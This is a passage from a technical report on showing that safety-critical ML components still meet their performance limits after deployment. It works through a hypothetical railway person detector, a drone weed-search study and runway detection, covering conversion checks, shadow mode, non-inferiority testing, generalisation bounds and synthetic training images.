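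Valot and colleagues link the two tolerances by calculating the lowest accuracy a trained classifier could have if each output shifted by the permitted amount. The same reasoning applies to the train camera. If conversion shifts no score by more than 0.02, it can change the outcome of an encounter only if that outcome depends on scores within 0.02 of the threshold. Suppose this is true of 30 of the encounters that the trained model detects. The inference model could then miss up to 130 encounters instead of 100, raising the miss rate from 2% to 2.6%. That increase exceeds the tolerance of 0.4 points, so the engineers would have to permit a smaller shift or improve the trained model.

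How closely the two models match depends on how precisely the engineers describe the trained one. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of description:

- the mathematical functions alone;
- the number formats as well, including what happens when a result is too large for its format;
- the order of every elementary operation;
- the assignment of operations to particular parts of the hardware, at which point the outputs can match bit for bit.

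Each level allows less difference than the last but takes more work. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) interprets the aim of the draft ARP6983/ED-324 standard as exact reproduction on the target hardware. The later approach of Valot and colleagues requires exact reproduction only if the trained model has used its whole error allowance. This seems more practical, since a tiny numerical difference that changes no detection does not affect safety.

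IMP-06 requires the applicant to verify that the transformations have not harmed the properties established for the trained model. EASA expects this verification to need specific methods, such as mathematical proof. IMP-07 requires an analysis of the differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the inference model. The applicant does not need this analysis if all the model's properties are verified on the target computer, which is a good reason to verify them there if the computer is fast enough.

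Under IMP-08, the applicant runs the test set on the inference model, explains any divergence from the trained model's results and passes the performance results to the safety assessment. Suppose the train camera's inference model misses 115 of the 5,000 laboratory encounters, 15 more than the trained model. Comparing the results encounter by encounter might show 25 new misses and 10 people whom only the inference model detects. If 20 of the 25 new misses are at night, the engineers should check whether the quantisation sample contained enough dark images.

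The building damage detector's loss of 3.24 points on its target computer is well explained. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* ruled out 8-bit rounding because the loss already appeared in 16-bit arithmetic, before any conversion to integers. The loss also affected only the model with a particular step for aligning two images. The likely cause was that the two software packages used different conventions for resampling an image, which engineers can correct.

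The team should use the inference model's result as the laboratory result when calculating the deviation. With 115 misses, the laboratory miss rate is 2.3%, and the deviation limit falls from 2.0 to 5.0 − 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.7 percentage points. If the team kept the trained model's 2.0% as the baseline, the loss from conversion would look like an effect of the railway in the field test.

IMP-09 requires tests of the inference model's stability when the input fluctuates, for example because of sensor noise. IMP-10 requires tests in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, and on inputs from outside the ODD. IMP-11 covers the complete ML component, for which EASA requires at least two test environments. In the first, which corresponds to stage 3, the component runs on the target computer. In the second, which corresponds to stage 4, it is part of its subsystem, with representative connections to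 other subsystems and to its sensors.

For stage 4, the team can point the train camera at a screen that shows stored images. The scene stays the same, but the test now uses the real lens, image sensor and cables, so the surroundings cannot be the reason if performance falls. However, a screen cannot reproduce the glare of a low sun, and its pixels may affect the result, so the team still needs outdoor tests.

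### Changing one element at a time

The clearest example of tracing a performance loss to its causes comes from agriculture. In *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects*, van Essen, van Henten and Kootstra tested a drone that searches a field for weeds. An ML model, trained by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation, chooses where to fly next, and a second model detects plants in the camera images. A rough map from an earlier, higher flight indicates where plants may be.

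The study replaced simulated elements with real ones over six levels. It measured recall, the share of plants that the drone found. Level 1 used 1,000 simulated fields. In levels 2 to 4, a simulated drone moved over seven large aerial images of real fields, each used in four orientations. Level 6 consisted of two real flights, and the study repeated levels 2 to 5 for the field and plant layout of those flights.

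| Level | Newly real element | Average recall | Recall, flight 1 | Recall, flight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.85 | – | – |
| 2 | Positions of the plants | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Rough map, made from the aerial image | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 4 | Plant detector, run on the aerial image | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Rough map, made during the actual flight | – | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 6 | Live camera and flight controller | – | 0.73 | 0.23 |

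By far the largest drop came between levels 4 and 5, where only the rough map changed. The map from the aerial image had contained 23% and 30% of the plants, while the map from the real high-altitude flight contained 5% for the first flight and none for the second. Without the intermediate levels, the team would have seen only that a drone with a simulated recall of 0.85 found 23% of the plants on its second flight, and might well have spent months improving the wrong model.

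Between levels 2 and 3, average recall rose slightly, but the flight path grew from 251 to 369 steps, a serious loss of efficiency for a drone with a limited battery. Measuring recall alone would have hidden this. A railway team should likewise record false alarms and detection distance at every stage, as well as the miss rate.

The last step is harder to interpret because the real camera images and the real flight controller were introduced at the same time. In single images, the share of plants detected fell from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.56 and 0.54. Van Essen and colleagues suspect that poorer live video and changing light caused the drop. A bench test of the video link could have checked the video explanation before take-off. Recall over the whole flight fell much less, because the drone needs to detect each plant only once. However, staff ended the real flights after 91 and 93 steps, while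 the simulated flights at level 5 lasted about 378, so the small difference between levels 5 and 6 is little evidence of the effect of real flight. With only two flights, the study can identify possible problems but not how large the loss would be on other fields.

Even in a perfect sequence of single changes, the error attributed to each change can depend on the order, because causes can reinforce each other. For example, a softer lens alone might add 1.0 point to the train camera's miss rate and 8-bit arithmetic alone 0.5, but together they might add 3.0, because blurred people score near the threshold and rounding pushes them below it. The team would attribute 1.0 point to the lens and 2.0 to the arithmetic if it changed the lens first, but 2.5 to the lens and 0.5 to the arithmetic if it changed the arithmetic first. Testing all four combinations reveals the interaction. This is practical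 on a bench but rarely on a moving train, so the team should reserve it for pairs that engineers expect to interact.

### Finding out what was really there

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing about every person the camera should have detected. This is fairly simple on a closed track, because the team puts the objects there. For the drone study, van Essen and colleagues set out plastic plants and surveyed their positions with high-precision satellite receivers. They counted a detection as correct if it was within about one grid cell of a surveyed plant. Plastic plants and test-track dummies stay in place and can be reused, but they vary less in shape and colour than real weeds and people.

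If volunteers move about, they can carry satellite receivers, but the clocks on the receivers and the train must agree closely. At 100 km/h, a train travels 2.8 m in a tenth of a second. A clock error of that size hardly matters for a person 400 m away in the middle of the track, but an error in the position of someone at the edge of a platform could change whether the team counts a correct detection or a false alarm.

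On a working line, nobody has placed or labelled the people. Reviewers can watch a random sample of the video, but encounters are too rare for this to find many. At one encounter per 500 hours, 1,000 hours of video would contain about two. A better method is to have a second system, such as a laser scanner or a slower and more sensitive detector, mark every moment when somebody might be on the track. Reviewers then check those moments without seeing the camera component's output, which could influence their judgement. If they checked only the moments when the component reported a person, they would find its false alarms but none of its misses.

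The second system also misses people. The team can estimate how many by adding another independent source, such as the drivers' reports. Suppose the scanner finds 90 people, the drivers report 80, and 72 people are in both sets. The drivers therefore reported 80% of the people the scanner found. If they reported the same share of everyone, there were 80 / 0.8 = 100 people. The two sources together found 98, so both missed about two. The estimate is too low if the same people are hard for both sources to detect. For example, a driver and a camera-based detector might both miss somebody in dark clothing at night. Using sources that work on different physical principles reduces this problem but does not remove it.

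### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the component runs on a train in ordinary service and the team records its outputs, but a human drives as usual. The component is exposed to real trespassers, dirt, glare and weather at no extra risk. Shadow mode can therefore test assumptions that a closed track cannot, such as whether one in five encounters happens at night. It is also the best chance to discover conditions missing from the ODD.

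However, it takes a lot of time. If 20 trains each run 5,000 hours a year, the fleet has about 200 encounters in that time, and a camera with a miss rate of 2.0% would miss about four of them. The installation also has to match the final one. If the camera sits behind the driver's windscreen because its intended place is not yet available, it records from a different viewpoint and through an extra layer of glass.

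The main difficulty with shadow mode is that a human drives the train and the component's outputs have no effect on it, so the test cannot show what those outputs would cause. If the component detects a person who isn't there, shadow mode records a harmless false alarm. In real operation, the train would brake, passengers might fall, and the driver might learn to distrust the system. Shadow mode doesn't fully test correct detections either. If the component controlled the brakes, hard braking could tip the camera slightly downwards and shift the person in the image, so that the component loses the detection and releases the brakes too early.

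A fault of this kind occurred in the drone study. On both real flights, the drone repeated the same movements without reaching new ground, and van Essen and colleagues had to end the flights by hand. Each decision determined the next camera image, which led to the same decision again. If a human pilot had flown the drone while the model only made suggestions, the pilot would have flown on and prevented the loop.

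The driver's actions also interrupt the test. A train at 60 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 200 m to stop. A driver may see a person and sound the horn, and the person may leave the track while the train is still 300 m away. If the camera has not reported the person by then, the encounter is neither a detection nor a miss, because the camera still had 100 m in which to do so. Leaving out all such encounters would bias the result, because drivers react earliest to the people who are easiest to see, and the remaining encounters would be harder than average. The team has to decide how to count these encounters before the test and should report the miss rate both with them counted as misses and with them left out.

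The team can test some of the consequences on a closed track, using dummies and connecting the component to the brakes. The brakes are real, but the encounters are staged. The team can also take a real encounter from shadow mode and simulate what would have happened if the train had braked, though everything after the first braking command depends on the simulator.

### Supervised operation

In supervised operation, the component controls the train or aircraft in service for the first time, while a driver or pilot watches and can take over. The team should start with a small part of the ODD, such as daytime operation at low speed, and expand to more of the ODD only when the results are good enough.

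If the supervisor intervenes early, everyone stays safe, but the team can't learn whether the component would have reacted in time. Waiting longer lets the team find out but leaves less time to correct a miss. Testing at lower speed eases this conflict because stopping distance falls with the square of the speed. From 30 km/h, the same train stops in about 50 m instead of 200 m, so the supervisor can wait much longer before braking. However, the results then apply directly only to 30 km/h, because at higher speeds the camera has to detect people from farther away.

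After months without a serious error, a supervising driver may also watch less carefully and intervene later. Fewer interventions could therefore mean that the component has improved or that the driver has stopped noticing its mistakes. The team can tell which by continuing to record the second sensor and having reviewers check its detections, as in shadow mode.

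## Calculating the deviation and its uncertainty

The train camera's field test takes place on its own line. Ordinary service would take 400,000 hours to produce 800 encounters, so the team closes the line to other traffic for 80 test runs and stages ten encounters on each, with volunteers or dummies in place of trespassers. The operator schedules the runs to match the times in its latest incident reports, and 32 of the 80 fall after dark, twice the share of night encounters that the developers assumed in the laboratory. Suppose that conversion to the vehicle's computer adds no misses this time, so the laboratory miss rate is still 2.0% and the deviation limit 2.0 percentage points.

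| Light | Laboratory encounters | Laboratory miss rate | Field encounters | Field misses | Field miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4,000 | 1.0% | 480 | 6 | 1.25% |
| Night | 1,000 | 6.0% | 320 | 22 | 6.9% |
| All | 5,000 | 2.0% | 800 | 28 | 3.5% |

The deviation is 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 points, which is below the limit. Before relying on that figure, the assessors need to know how much of it comes from the extra night encounters and how much it could vary by chance.

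### Re-weighting the laboratory result

A larger share of night encounters raises the overall miss rate even if the camera gets no worse. Pai accounts for this by defining a model's probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which it fails.

To remove this effect, the assessors calculate what the laboratory miss rate would have been with the field's mix of conditions. Day encounters make up 60% of the field test and night encounters 40%:

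re-weighted laboratory rate = 0.6 × 1.0% + 0.4 × 6.0% = 3.0%

The mix accounts for 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 point of the 1.5-point deviation. The other 0.5 points are unexplained and could come from the new surroundings, the camera's mounting, an unrecorded condition, or chance. The split changes slightly if the assessors instead apply the laboratory's mix to the field rates. This gives 0.8 × 1.25% + 0.2 × 6.9% = 2.4%, which leaves 0.4 points unexplained.

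Statisticians call the general method importance weighting. Each laboratory encounter gets a weight equal to its condition's share in the field divided by its share in the laboratory. A night encounter counts 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 times and a day encounter 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 times, so the 100 laboratory misses become 60 × 2 + 40 × 0.75 = 150, or 3.0% of 5,000. Large weights make the result sensitive to individual misses. If only 50 of the laboratory encounters had been at night, each would have a weight of 40, and one extra night miss would raise the re-weighted rate by 0.8 percentage points.

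*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that the method assumes only the frequencies of the inputs have changed, not the relation between an input and its correct output. For the train camera, this means that a night encounter on the line must be as hard as one in the laboratory. If the line is darker, or the lens gets dirty in winter, the laboratory's 6.0% is the wrong rate to re-weight. The paper notes that research has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change originates, and it addresses cases where the population and the quality of the data change together. A railway should expect both to change together, because winter brings dirt and condensation as well as longer nights.

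Dividing the conditions more finely makes the assumption more plausible, since wet nights in the field are more like wet nights in the laboratory than like nights in general. But every division leaves fewer encounters in each group, which makes the rates less certain.

### The uncertainty of the difference

If the team repeated the field test under the same conditions, it would not get exactly 28 misses again. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one repetition to the next. For the difference between two independent proportions it is

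SE = √[ *F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + *L*(1 − *L*)/*m* ],

where *F* is the field miss rate in *n* encounters and *L* the laboratory miss rate in *m* encounters. For the train camera,

SE = √[ 0.035 × 0.965/800 + 0.02 × 0.98/5,000 ] = 0.0068, or 0.68 points.

The field test contributes over 90% of the quantity under the square root. Testing more encounters in the laboratory would therefore hardly reduce the uncertainty at this stage.

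A safety assessment is concerned with how bad the deviation could be, so it needs an upper bound. The one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimate:

upper bound = 1.5 + 1.645 × 0.68 = 2.6 points

A bound calculated this way is above the true deviation in about 95% of field tests. The estimated deviation of 1.5 points is under the limit of 2.0, but the bound is not, so the team has not shown that the camera complies.

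The multiplier 1.645 is based on chance errors following a symmetrical bell curve, which is only roughly true of 28 misses and less so of the 6 misses by day. Newcombe's method, which accounts for the lopsided distribution of small counts, gives an upper bound of about 2.8 points. The verdict is the same here but might differ in a closer case, so the assessors should fix the method in advance, along with the limit.

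The re-weighted comparison leads to the same verdict. If 40% of real encounters happen at night, the laboratory rate used to derive the limit should be 3.0%, which lowers the limit to 5.0 − 3.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 point. The deviation falls to 0.5 points, with an upper bound of about 1.7. The highest field rate allowed is 4.0% in both versions, so re-weighting helps explain the deviation but does not make the camera safer.

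### Testing against the limit

An applicant who only had to report "no significant difference" between the laboratory and the field could pass by testing as little as possible. A test of significance assumes that the two miss rates are equal unless there is strong evidence against this, which a small field test can rarely provide. Suppose the team had staged only 100 encounters and the camera had missed 5. The deviation would be 3.0 points, well over the limit, but with a standard error of 2.2 points it would not be significant.

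The same test would also penalise collecting more data. With 1,200 misses in 50,000 field encounters, the miss rate would be 2.4% and the deviation of 0.4 percentage points would be statistically significant, even though it is far below the limit and its upper bound is only about 0.7 percentage points.

The assessment needs a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. This method reverses the starting assumption, so the assessors assume that the deviation is at least 2.0 points and the applicant has to produce data that contradict this. The applicant succeeds if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the deviation is below 2.0 points. A small test now makes success harder, because less data puts the bound further above the measured deviation.

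For the train camera, the evidence against the starting assumption is weak. If the true deviation were exactly 2.0 points, a field result of 3.5% or better would occur in about 23% of tests. The corresponding lower bound is 0.4 points, so the team has not shown that the camera exceeds the limit either. The result is inconclusive, and the camera does not pass because the applicant has to prove compliance.

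The 95% confidence level is also a choice. At this level, a camera whose true deviation is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. Assessors may well want 99% for a function whose failure could kill someone. That raises the multiplier to 2.33 and the camera's upper bound to 3.1 points.

### Encounters from the same run

The calculation so far treats the 800 encounters as independent, but the ten encounters of one run share the weather, the state of the lens and perhaps a slightly misaligned camera. If the camera misses one person, it is more likely to miss another on the same run.

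The assessors can estimate the strength of the effect from how the misses are distributed across runs. Suppose that 69 of the 80 runs have no misses and the other 11 account for all 28, including one run with five. If the misses were independent, only about 56 runs would have none. The assessors divide the variance of the number of misses per run (0.94) by the variance expected from independent encounters (10 × 0.035 × 0.965 = 0.34), which gives a ratio of 2.8.

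This ratio is the design effect. For runs of equal size, it follows from the number of encounters per run, *k*, and the correlation *ρ* between the outcomes of two encounters on the same run:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The 800 encounters therefore provide only as much information as 800 / 2.8 = 286 independent ones. Multiplying the field part of the variance by 2.8 raises the standard error from 0.68 to 1.1 points, and the upper bound becomes 1.5 + 1.645 × 1.1 = 3.3 points. The earlier bound of 2.6 points was too low because it treated the encounters as independent.

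The correlation of 0.2 is assumed for this example. A real team would have to estimate it, and with few runs the estimate is uncertain. The team could instead use the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 80 runs at random from the 80 in the test, allowing repeats, recalculates the deviation, and does this several thousand times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty without a separate estimate of the correlation. The computer must draw whole runs, because drawing single encounters would repeat the original mistake of ignoring the correlation. Runs can also resemble each other, for example if the team made 20 of them in the same foggy week, and the computer should then draw whole weeks.

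The choice of mix can affect the result even more than the correlation does. Suppose someone finds after the test that the operator's latest reports overstated the night share, and that 20% was right after all. Weighting the field rates by that share gives a deviation of 0.4 points. Even with the design effect, the upper bound is only about 1.8 points, so the camera would pass. The assessors therefore have to fix the mix before the test, as they do the limit.

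Under the separate limits derived earlier, both of which were 3.0 points, the camera's results look like this once the design effect is included:

| Light | Deviation | Upper bound | Limit | Compliance shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | +0.25 | 1.7 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Night | +0.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | No |

The night limit is already based on the assumption that the operator slows the train after dark. The team lacks evidence about night encounters, and more daytime runs would not provide it.

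### How many runs would be needed

Suppose the team wants to test the camera against the overall limit of 2.0 points and expects the field miss rate to stay at 3.5%. The upper bound must then lie no more than 0.5 points above the estimate. Solving the formula for the number of field encounters gives

*n* = 2.8 × 0.035 × 0.965 / [ (0.005/1.645)² − 0.02 × 0.98/5,000 ] ≈ 17,800,

or about 1,780 runs instead of 80. Staging fewer encounters on each run would reduce the total number of encounters but require more runs.

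| Encounters per run | Design effect | Independent encounters each run is worth | Runs needed | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6,350 | 6,350 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2,290 | 11,400 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1,780 | 17,800 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 1,520 | 30,500 |

With a correlation of 0.2 between encounters in the same run, a run provides no more information than 1 / 0.2 = 5 independent encounters, however many people the team places along the track, so placing twenty people instead of ten adds little.

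With 1,780 runs, the camera would have only a 50% chance of passing, because if its true deviation is 1.5 points, the next estimate is as likely to fall above that figure as below it. An 80% chance would take over 75,000 runs, because the laboratory result's own uncertainty accounts for almost all of the permitted error. A larger laboratory test would reduce that number. With 50,000 laboratory encounters instead of 5,000, about 2,600 runs would be enough. An assessor who only wants to know whether the field miss rate is below 4.0% can leave out the laboratory's uncertainty, and would need about 1,020 runs for a 50% chance.

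These numbers are so large because the estimate is close to the limit. If the developers improved the camera until its true field rate was 2.5%, about 210 runs would give it an 80% chance of passing. Separate limits also reduce the number of runs needed. At the present rates, about 160 night runs would bring the night bound down to its limit, since slowing the train has made a higher miss rate tolerable. Improving the component or restricting its use will therefore often be cheaper than running enough tests to prove that a barely adequate component meets its limit.

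A team should make this calculation before the field test, when it can still change the plan. Take a camera that performs exactly as it did in the laboratory, by day and by night. On this line its true miss rate is 3.0%, comfortably under the permitted 4.0%, but in a test of 80 runs it would pass only about one time in four. A failure in such a test says little about the camera. (Much lower tolerable rates, at which the team might expect no misses at all, need a different calculation.)

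### EASA's generalisation bounds

Under EASA's aviation guidance (Issue 2), the applicant states beforehand how much worse the model could perform on new data, instead of measuring the deviation after a field test. Objective LM-04 requires the applicant to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. Under LM-09, the applicant measures the trained model's performance on the test set, passes the result to the safety assessment and explains any divergence from the metrics used for LM-04. LM-14 then requires the applicant to check the bounds against the test set.

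EASA defines the generalisation gap of a model *f*, trained on a data set *D* and measured with an error metric *m*, as

*G*(*f*, *D*) = ‖ *E*out(*f*, *m*) − *E*in(*f*, *D*, *m*) ‖,

where *E*in is the error on the training data and *E*out the expected error in operation. This differs from the deviation in two ways. The gap has no sign, and its starting point is the training error, which is usually lower than the error on a separate test set. If the train camera missed 0.5% of the encounters in its training data and misses 3.5% in operation, its gap is 3.0 points and its deviation 1.5.

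A generalisation bound is a statement about probability:

P( *G* < *ε* ) > 1 − *δ*

For example, with *ε* = 0.02 and *δ* = 0.05, the gap would stay under 2 points for at least 95% of the training sets the developers might have drawn from the same source.

The oldest bounds of this kind rest on the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, published in 1971. They depend on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost any labels, including wrong ones, so a low training error is weak evidence that the model has learned something general. EASA gives the bound as

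*G* < √[ ( *d* · log(2*N*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*) ) / *N* ],

where *d* is the VC dimension, *N* the number of training examples and log the natural logarithm.

For a model family with a VC dimension of 100,000, a million training images and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is

√[ (100,000 × log 20 + log 20) / 1,000,000 ] = √0.30 = 0.55.

The error in operation could thus be up to 55 percentage points higher than the training error. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so this bound does not rule out that the model is guessing. To reduce the bound to 1 percentage point, the developers would need about 12 billion labelled images. Modern image detectors have millions of parameters, and their VC dimension is probably much higher than 100,000.

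EASA notes that the bounds for large models are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposed using generalisation bounds in the hazard analysis, where the resulting probability of a hazard must stay below a tolerable rate. It already pointed out that the traditional bounds fail for deep networks, even though such networks often generalise very well. Newer bounds, based on how far a network can be compressed, were still orders of magnitude above the measured error. These bounds ranked models in roughly the right order, which helps a developer choose between two models but does not provide the figure needed for a safety assessment.

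Later experiments gave better results only for smaller networks. *MLEAP*, the executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues of the research project that EASA commissioned, reports that some bounds were precise for moderately sized networks in the aviation tasks, but those for deep networks were inconclusive. Some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlated negatively with generalisation, so a developer who trusted them would have chosen the worse model. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with other evidence, such as statistical hypothesis tests, simulation and error analysis.

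According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA's draft Issue 03 splits objective LM-04 into S-LM-06, for bounds established before testing, and SU-LM-14, for bounds established afterwards. LM-09 becomes SU-LM-10. The paper describes the theoretical bounds as still too loose for large networks to satisfy S-LM-06.

Developers can avoid the problem for a few components. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes networks that replace large tables of collision-avoidance advice. The inputs are a few numbers on a fixed grid, so the developers could run each network on every grid point, up to about four million for one network, and store the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. The generalisation gap on the grid is then zero by construction. This is not feasible for camera images, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions.

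### Bounds from the test set

For a camera, the usable bounds come from the test set. EASA accepts bounds of this kind for the time being, because they do not depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set in addition to the training data. The simplest one follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent measurements:

*ε* = √[ log(2/*δ*) / (2*n*) ]

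For 5,000 independent laboratory encounters at 95% confidence, *ε* = √(3.69 / 10,000) = 0.019, or 1.9 points. The camera's true miss rate under laboratory conditions is therefore at most 2.0 + 1.9 = 3.9%, regardless of how many parameters the network has. The same formula gives the 26,393 independent samples that Pai requires for the runway-sign detector at a tolerance of 1.2 points and 99.9% confidence.

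Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest, so its bound is wider than necessary when the rate is low. For 100 misses in 5,000 encounters, an exact calculation gives a one-sided upper bound of about 2.4%, so an applicant with a low miss rate has little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality. Both calculations assume that the developers did not choose the model by its score on the same test set. If they picked the best of 20 versions that way, a simple correction divides *δ* by 20, which widens Hoeffding's bound from 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points.

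The more serious condition is that operation must resemble the test set. The bound allows for the chance that the laboratory encounters were unusually easy, but not for a change in operating conditions. Suppose 60% of the encounters on a line happen at night, and the camera has the same miss rates as in the laboratory, 1% by day and 6% at night. Its overall miss rate is then 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.0%, which is above the 3.9% that the bound appeared to guarantee.

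Kaindl and Kramer note that attempts to improve a model can undermine this condition. In their method, if a bound is too high, the developers train the model on more data, especially edge cases and near misses. Adding such cases changes the mix, and the data may then no longer match operation. They suggest giving a model separate failure probabilities for separate situations, just as hardware has different failure probabilities at different temperatures. For the train camera, the exact upper bounds from the laboratory are then about 1.3% by day and 7.4% at night, and the assessors can combine them for any line whose night share they know.

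A field test removes part of this problem because its encounters come from the real line, but eighty runs in one winter are still a sample of that winter. Their upper bound of 3.3 points applies to summer only if somebody can argue that summer is no harder for the camera.

### Estimating performance without labels

Field encounters are expensive mainly because someone has to establish what was really there. Several recent methods try to estimate a model's performance under new conditions from unlabelled data, such as the images a train records in ordinary service. If these methods were accurate enough, a team could check the camera in every season without staging encounters.

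Many of these methods start from the model's own confidence scores. If a model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, its average confidence on new images is a fair estimate of its accuracy on them. But unfamiliar conditions can affect the confidence scores as well as the detections. For example, a model that fails to recognise a person in grey clothing may still report with high confidence that the track is clear. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a change of conditions amplifies a model's biases, so estimates that rely only on its outputs become less closely related to its true performance.

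Li and colleagues check the model under test against a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on very broad data. They adjust the foundation model's confidence scores to match those of the tested model. They then combine the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measure how often the tested model agrees with the combination. They found consistent and substantial improvements over earlier methods across a range of data sets and model designs. The estimate still fails where both models make the same mistake, and both are likely to miss a person who is barely visible in the image.

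*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two label-free methods for estimating a radar detector's error rate as the distribution of its outputs drifts. The better method, POT, is less sensitive to the drift because it compares the outputs with the distribution of labels in the training data rather than with the detector's own recent predictions. Most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate, which gives an idea of the accuracy now possible.

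An error of 0.1 is 10 percentage points, five times the train camera's deviation limit. A method with that accuracy could show that a detector has stopped working in heavy snow, but it could not distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 4%. The training labels would probably also be a poor reference for the train camera, because people appear in its training images far more often than on the line.

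Another approach is to train an evaluator, a separate model that predicts accuracy. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers measured how far each of many labelled data sets differed from the training data, then trained the evaluator to predict the model's accuracy on each set from that difference. An evaluator built from some models may not suit a new model design, so *Learning to Evaluate* uses meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt quickly to new tasks. For a railway, obtaining the labelled data sets is the greater obstacle. An evaluator can learn how fog affects accuracy only from foggy encounters with known outcomes, and a team with enough of those could calculate the miss rate directly.

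These methods can help a team decide which encounters to label, but none of them can yet replace labelled encounters in a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points. If the estimates suggest that the camera does worst on wet nights in one cutting, the team should do its next test runs there on wet nights.

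## Runway detection from aircraft cameras

Most published scores for runway detectors come from synthetic images, and the few flight tests use different measures. This makes laboratory and field results harder to compare than in the hypothetical train camera example, where both were miss rates per encounter.

Camera-based runway detection is meant to let aircraft land without radio guidance from the ground. According to Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an aircraft meant to land almost anywhere cannot rely on every airport having navigation equipment. Airbus chose neural networks because hand-written rules for recognising features in an image fail too easily outside controlled surroundings.

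### From an image to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into three stages. A detector first draws a box around the runway. A second model then examines only that part of the image and marks key points, typically the runway's four corners. Finally, the system uses only conventional geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from these points.

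A single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one farther away, so the system also needs the runway's width. Suppose the database gives a width of 30 m but the runway is 33 m wide. At a true distance of 2,000 m, the system will calculate about 1,820 m even if the ML component marks every corner perfectly, so a good detector score does not guarantee a correct position.

For the later stages, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, 2025) presents a model that estimates the uncertainty of each key point, which helps the system reject faulty outputs.

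Here, an encounter is one approach to one runway. The component misses the runway if it has not detected the runway by the distance at which guidance must begin. Most studies instead report average precision for single images. They count a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, and usually average the score over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

### Why developers train on synthetic images

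Real approaches are expensive to film, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PASS* that testers cannot freely introduce bad visibility, sensor faults or rare failures in flight. Labelling adds to the cost. The Swiss company Daedalean used over 200,000 real images from 14 airports for the landing system that Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. A trained annotator needed about 20 seconds per image, or roughly 1,100 hours in total.

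Few other developers have so many real images. For *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had real images from 27 US airports, but images from the same airport looked much alike. The first version of LARD, a public data set for runway detection, contains about 1,800 real images, which its developers took from YouTube videos and labelled by hand.

A simulator can show any airport at any hour and label the images automatically. The labels are exact only if the runway's coordinates match the simulated scene. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same runway can lie in slightly different places in different image sources, and that an error of a few metres at one corner makes a label unusable. They therefore measured the runway corners separately in each source.

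### LARD 2.0 and the edge of the ODD

LARD 2.0 contains about 110,000 synthetic images. They come from three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), which lay satellite pictures over a model of the terrain, and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). The images show 260 of the world's busiest airports. Bougacha and colleagues reserved about half of the airports for testing, so no test runway appears in the training set.

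The operational design domain (ODD) covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway, in good weather only. The aircraft must be within 3° of the centre line and on a descent path between 1.8° and 5.2°, and the permitted roll narrows from 30° to 10° as it gets closer. A runway belongs to the "Extended ODD" if at least one of these values is outside its range but within twice the limit.

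Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the ODD and another on both groups. Each score in this table is an average precision out of 100:

| Runways used in training | Score if only runways inside the ODD count | Score if runways near its edge count too |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | 69.7 | 65.0 |
| Inside and near the edge | 62.7 | 69.4 |

The second detector's score rises by 6.7 points from one column to the other, although its outputs are the same and only the list of correct answers has changed. When an overlap of 50% is enough, the score rises by nearly 10 points, from 87.0 to 96.7. A team that left out runways near the edge in the laboratory but counted them in flight could therefore measure a large deviation that has nothing to do with the aircraft.

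Bougacha and colleagues propose reducing this problem with an extended score, which counts whichever near-edge runways give the detector its best result. This makes comparisons between detectors more stable, but the score would be unsuitable for a deviation limit, because the outputs under test would determine which runways count. By definition, the extended score can never be lower than the score for runways inside the ODD, but the first detector's published scores are 68.8 and 69.7, respectively.

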